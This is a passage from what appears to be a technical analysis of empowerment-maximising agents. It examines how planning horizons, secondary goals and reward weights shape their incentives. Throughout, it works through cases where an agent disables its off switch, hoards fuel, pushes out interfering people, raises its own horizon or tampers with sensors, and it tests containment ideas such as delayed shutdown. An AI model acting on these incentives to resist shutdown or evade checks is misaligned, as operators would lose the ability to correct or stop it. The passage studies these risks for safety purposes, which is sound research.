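The designer could also limit the planning horizon to contain these behaviours. A planner that adds up empowerment over a fixed number of future steps, without discounting, takes the ten-step detour only if it plans more than 15 steps ahead. With a limit of 15 steps and a five-step measuring horizon, nothing more than 20 steps ahead can affect its choices. This works as long as actions don't become longer, but it also prevents the agent from preparing for distant dangers.

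The limit on the horizon also has to stay in place. Suppose an agent can change its own settings and scores each possible future with the horizon it would have then. On open ground, increasing *n* from 5 to 50 raises its score from 5.93 bits to 12.32, so it makes the change. An agent that scores the future with its present horizon gains nothing by increasing *n*. The designer therefore has to choose between the present and future horizon for scoring, as with sensors.

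Researchers might also let the agent adjust its horizon. Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the smallest possible *n* and increase it if it finds no differences between its options. This would help the agent find something useful to do, but *n* would no longer be a fixed limit.

A very long measuring horizon can remove some of the agent's preferences. In a closed ten-by-ten room, the agent can reach 59 cells from near the centre within five steps but only 21 from a corner. With an 18-step horizon, it can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position has 6.64 bits of empowerment and the agent has no reason to move. It would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because shutdown would reduce its empowerment to zero.

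### Empowerment as a secondary goal

Another reply is that a robot would normally have a main task, with empowerment as a secondary goal. Salge and Polani suggest using such secondary criteria to choose between actions that accomplish the main task equally well. They also treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the main task.

A secondary goal can still affect behaviour when more than one plan completes the task. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to deliver a parcel to a place 20 steps away. Disabling its off switch takes one step, so it can do that and still deliver on time. Even if empowerment only breaks ties between successful plans, the robot has a reason to disable the switch. The task itself may also give it a reason, since it can't deliver the parcel if someone turns it off.

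If the designer instead adds empowerment to the task reward, a small weight on it doesn't guarantee a small effect, because the planning horizon also matters. Suppose disabling the switch loses the agent one unit of task reward and removes the 2% risk of shutdown at each step. Ignoring the task reward lost through shutdown, a greedy maximiser with a one-step measuring horizon disables the switch only if the weight exceeds about 22 units of reward per bit. A long-range planner with γ = 0.99 and the same measuring horizon gains 156 bits in total, so it disables the switch if the weight exceeds about 0.0064.

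Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine the two goals differently. Their agent maximises empowerment over only those ways of acting that keep its expected task reward above a chosen level:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S_{\text{after } n \text{ steps}}\mid s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)]\ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Here *Q* is the agent's expected reward if it carries out a sequence of actions and then acts optimally. The parameter μ controls how strongly the task influences the agent.

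In grid-world tests of the method, the agent lost one unit of reward per step until it reached a goal. In one world, the shortest route led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. With μ = 0.03, an agent approaching the tunnel stopped at the entrance. With μ = 0.04, it stopped one cell inside. With μ = 0.17, it went through the tunnel and reached the goal.

When the task had too little influence, this agent did too little instead of seizing more control. But the grid contained no resources to hoard, no off switch and no other agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a task would prevent those behaviours.

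A physical robot showed a similar conflict between a task and empowerment. Salge and Polani describe a robot built by Leu and colleagues in 2013 that followed a person while trying to maintain its own empowerment. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage between it and the person. Leu and colleagues had directly programmed the robot to follow the person, and their model didn't include the person's behaviour.

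Salge and Polani also discuss how to combine a robot's empowerment with a person's. They imagine a robot that must either scratch one person slightly or let all the robots on earth be destroyed. If avoiding harm to people always comes first, the robot must not scratch the person. But maximising human empowerment over a longer period would favour the scratch, because people would otherwise lose the robots' help and protection.

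One conjecture is that a long enough horizon might naturally balance the goals. But a longer horizon would also give the robot more reason to preserve itself, which works against containment.

### What a short horizon leaves of each behaviour

A short horizon reduces an agent's reason to resist shutdown but doesn't remove it. With a 2% risk per step, disabling the switch gains 0.57 bits over five steps and 7.83 over 50. An operator could take advantage of a short horizon by making shutdown happen, for example, ten steps after someone presses the switch, with no way for the agent to cancel it. A greedy maximiser with a five-step horizon would never have a reason to prevent the press, because the shutdown would be too far away to count. By the time it was close enough, the agent couldn't stop it. This wouldn't work on a long-range planner with γ = 0.99, because about 90% of its discounted total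 comes after the tenth step.

A short horizon limits hoarding only if it also limits how much of a resource the agent can use. The ordinary fuel agent burns one unit per step, so with a five-step horizon it gains nothing from holding more than five units. An agent that can burn extra fuel to move faster has a reason to pick up every can it passes, even with the same horizon.

A greedy maximiser with a short horizon has no reason to act against people who won't affect it within that horizon. It may still push out someone who is interfering now, and later consequences are less likely to deter it. For example, an agent with a five-step horizon ignores the risk that other people will respond by shutting it down 20 steps later.

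Sensor tampering doesn't require a long horizon if the sensor is within reach. On open ground, a screen that records the agent's actions adds nothing to one-step empowerment, because the position sensor already distinguishes all five actions. Over two steps, the screen raises empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. If the agent is shut in a single cell, the screen raises one-step empowerment from zero to 2.32 bits.

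A short horizon can prevent tampering that requires long preparation. A greedy maximiser wouldn't spend ten steps at lower empowerment collecting parts for a screen that it couldn't use within its horizon. But it would switch on a screen already next to it, so a designer who relies on a short horizon also has to keep the agent's sensors out of its reach.
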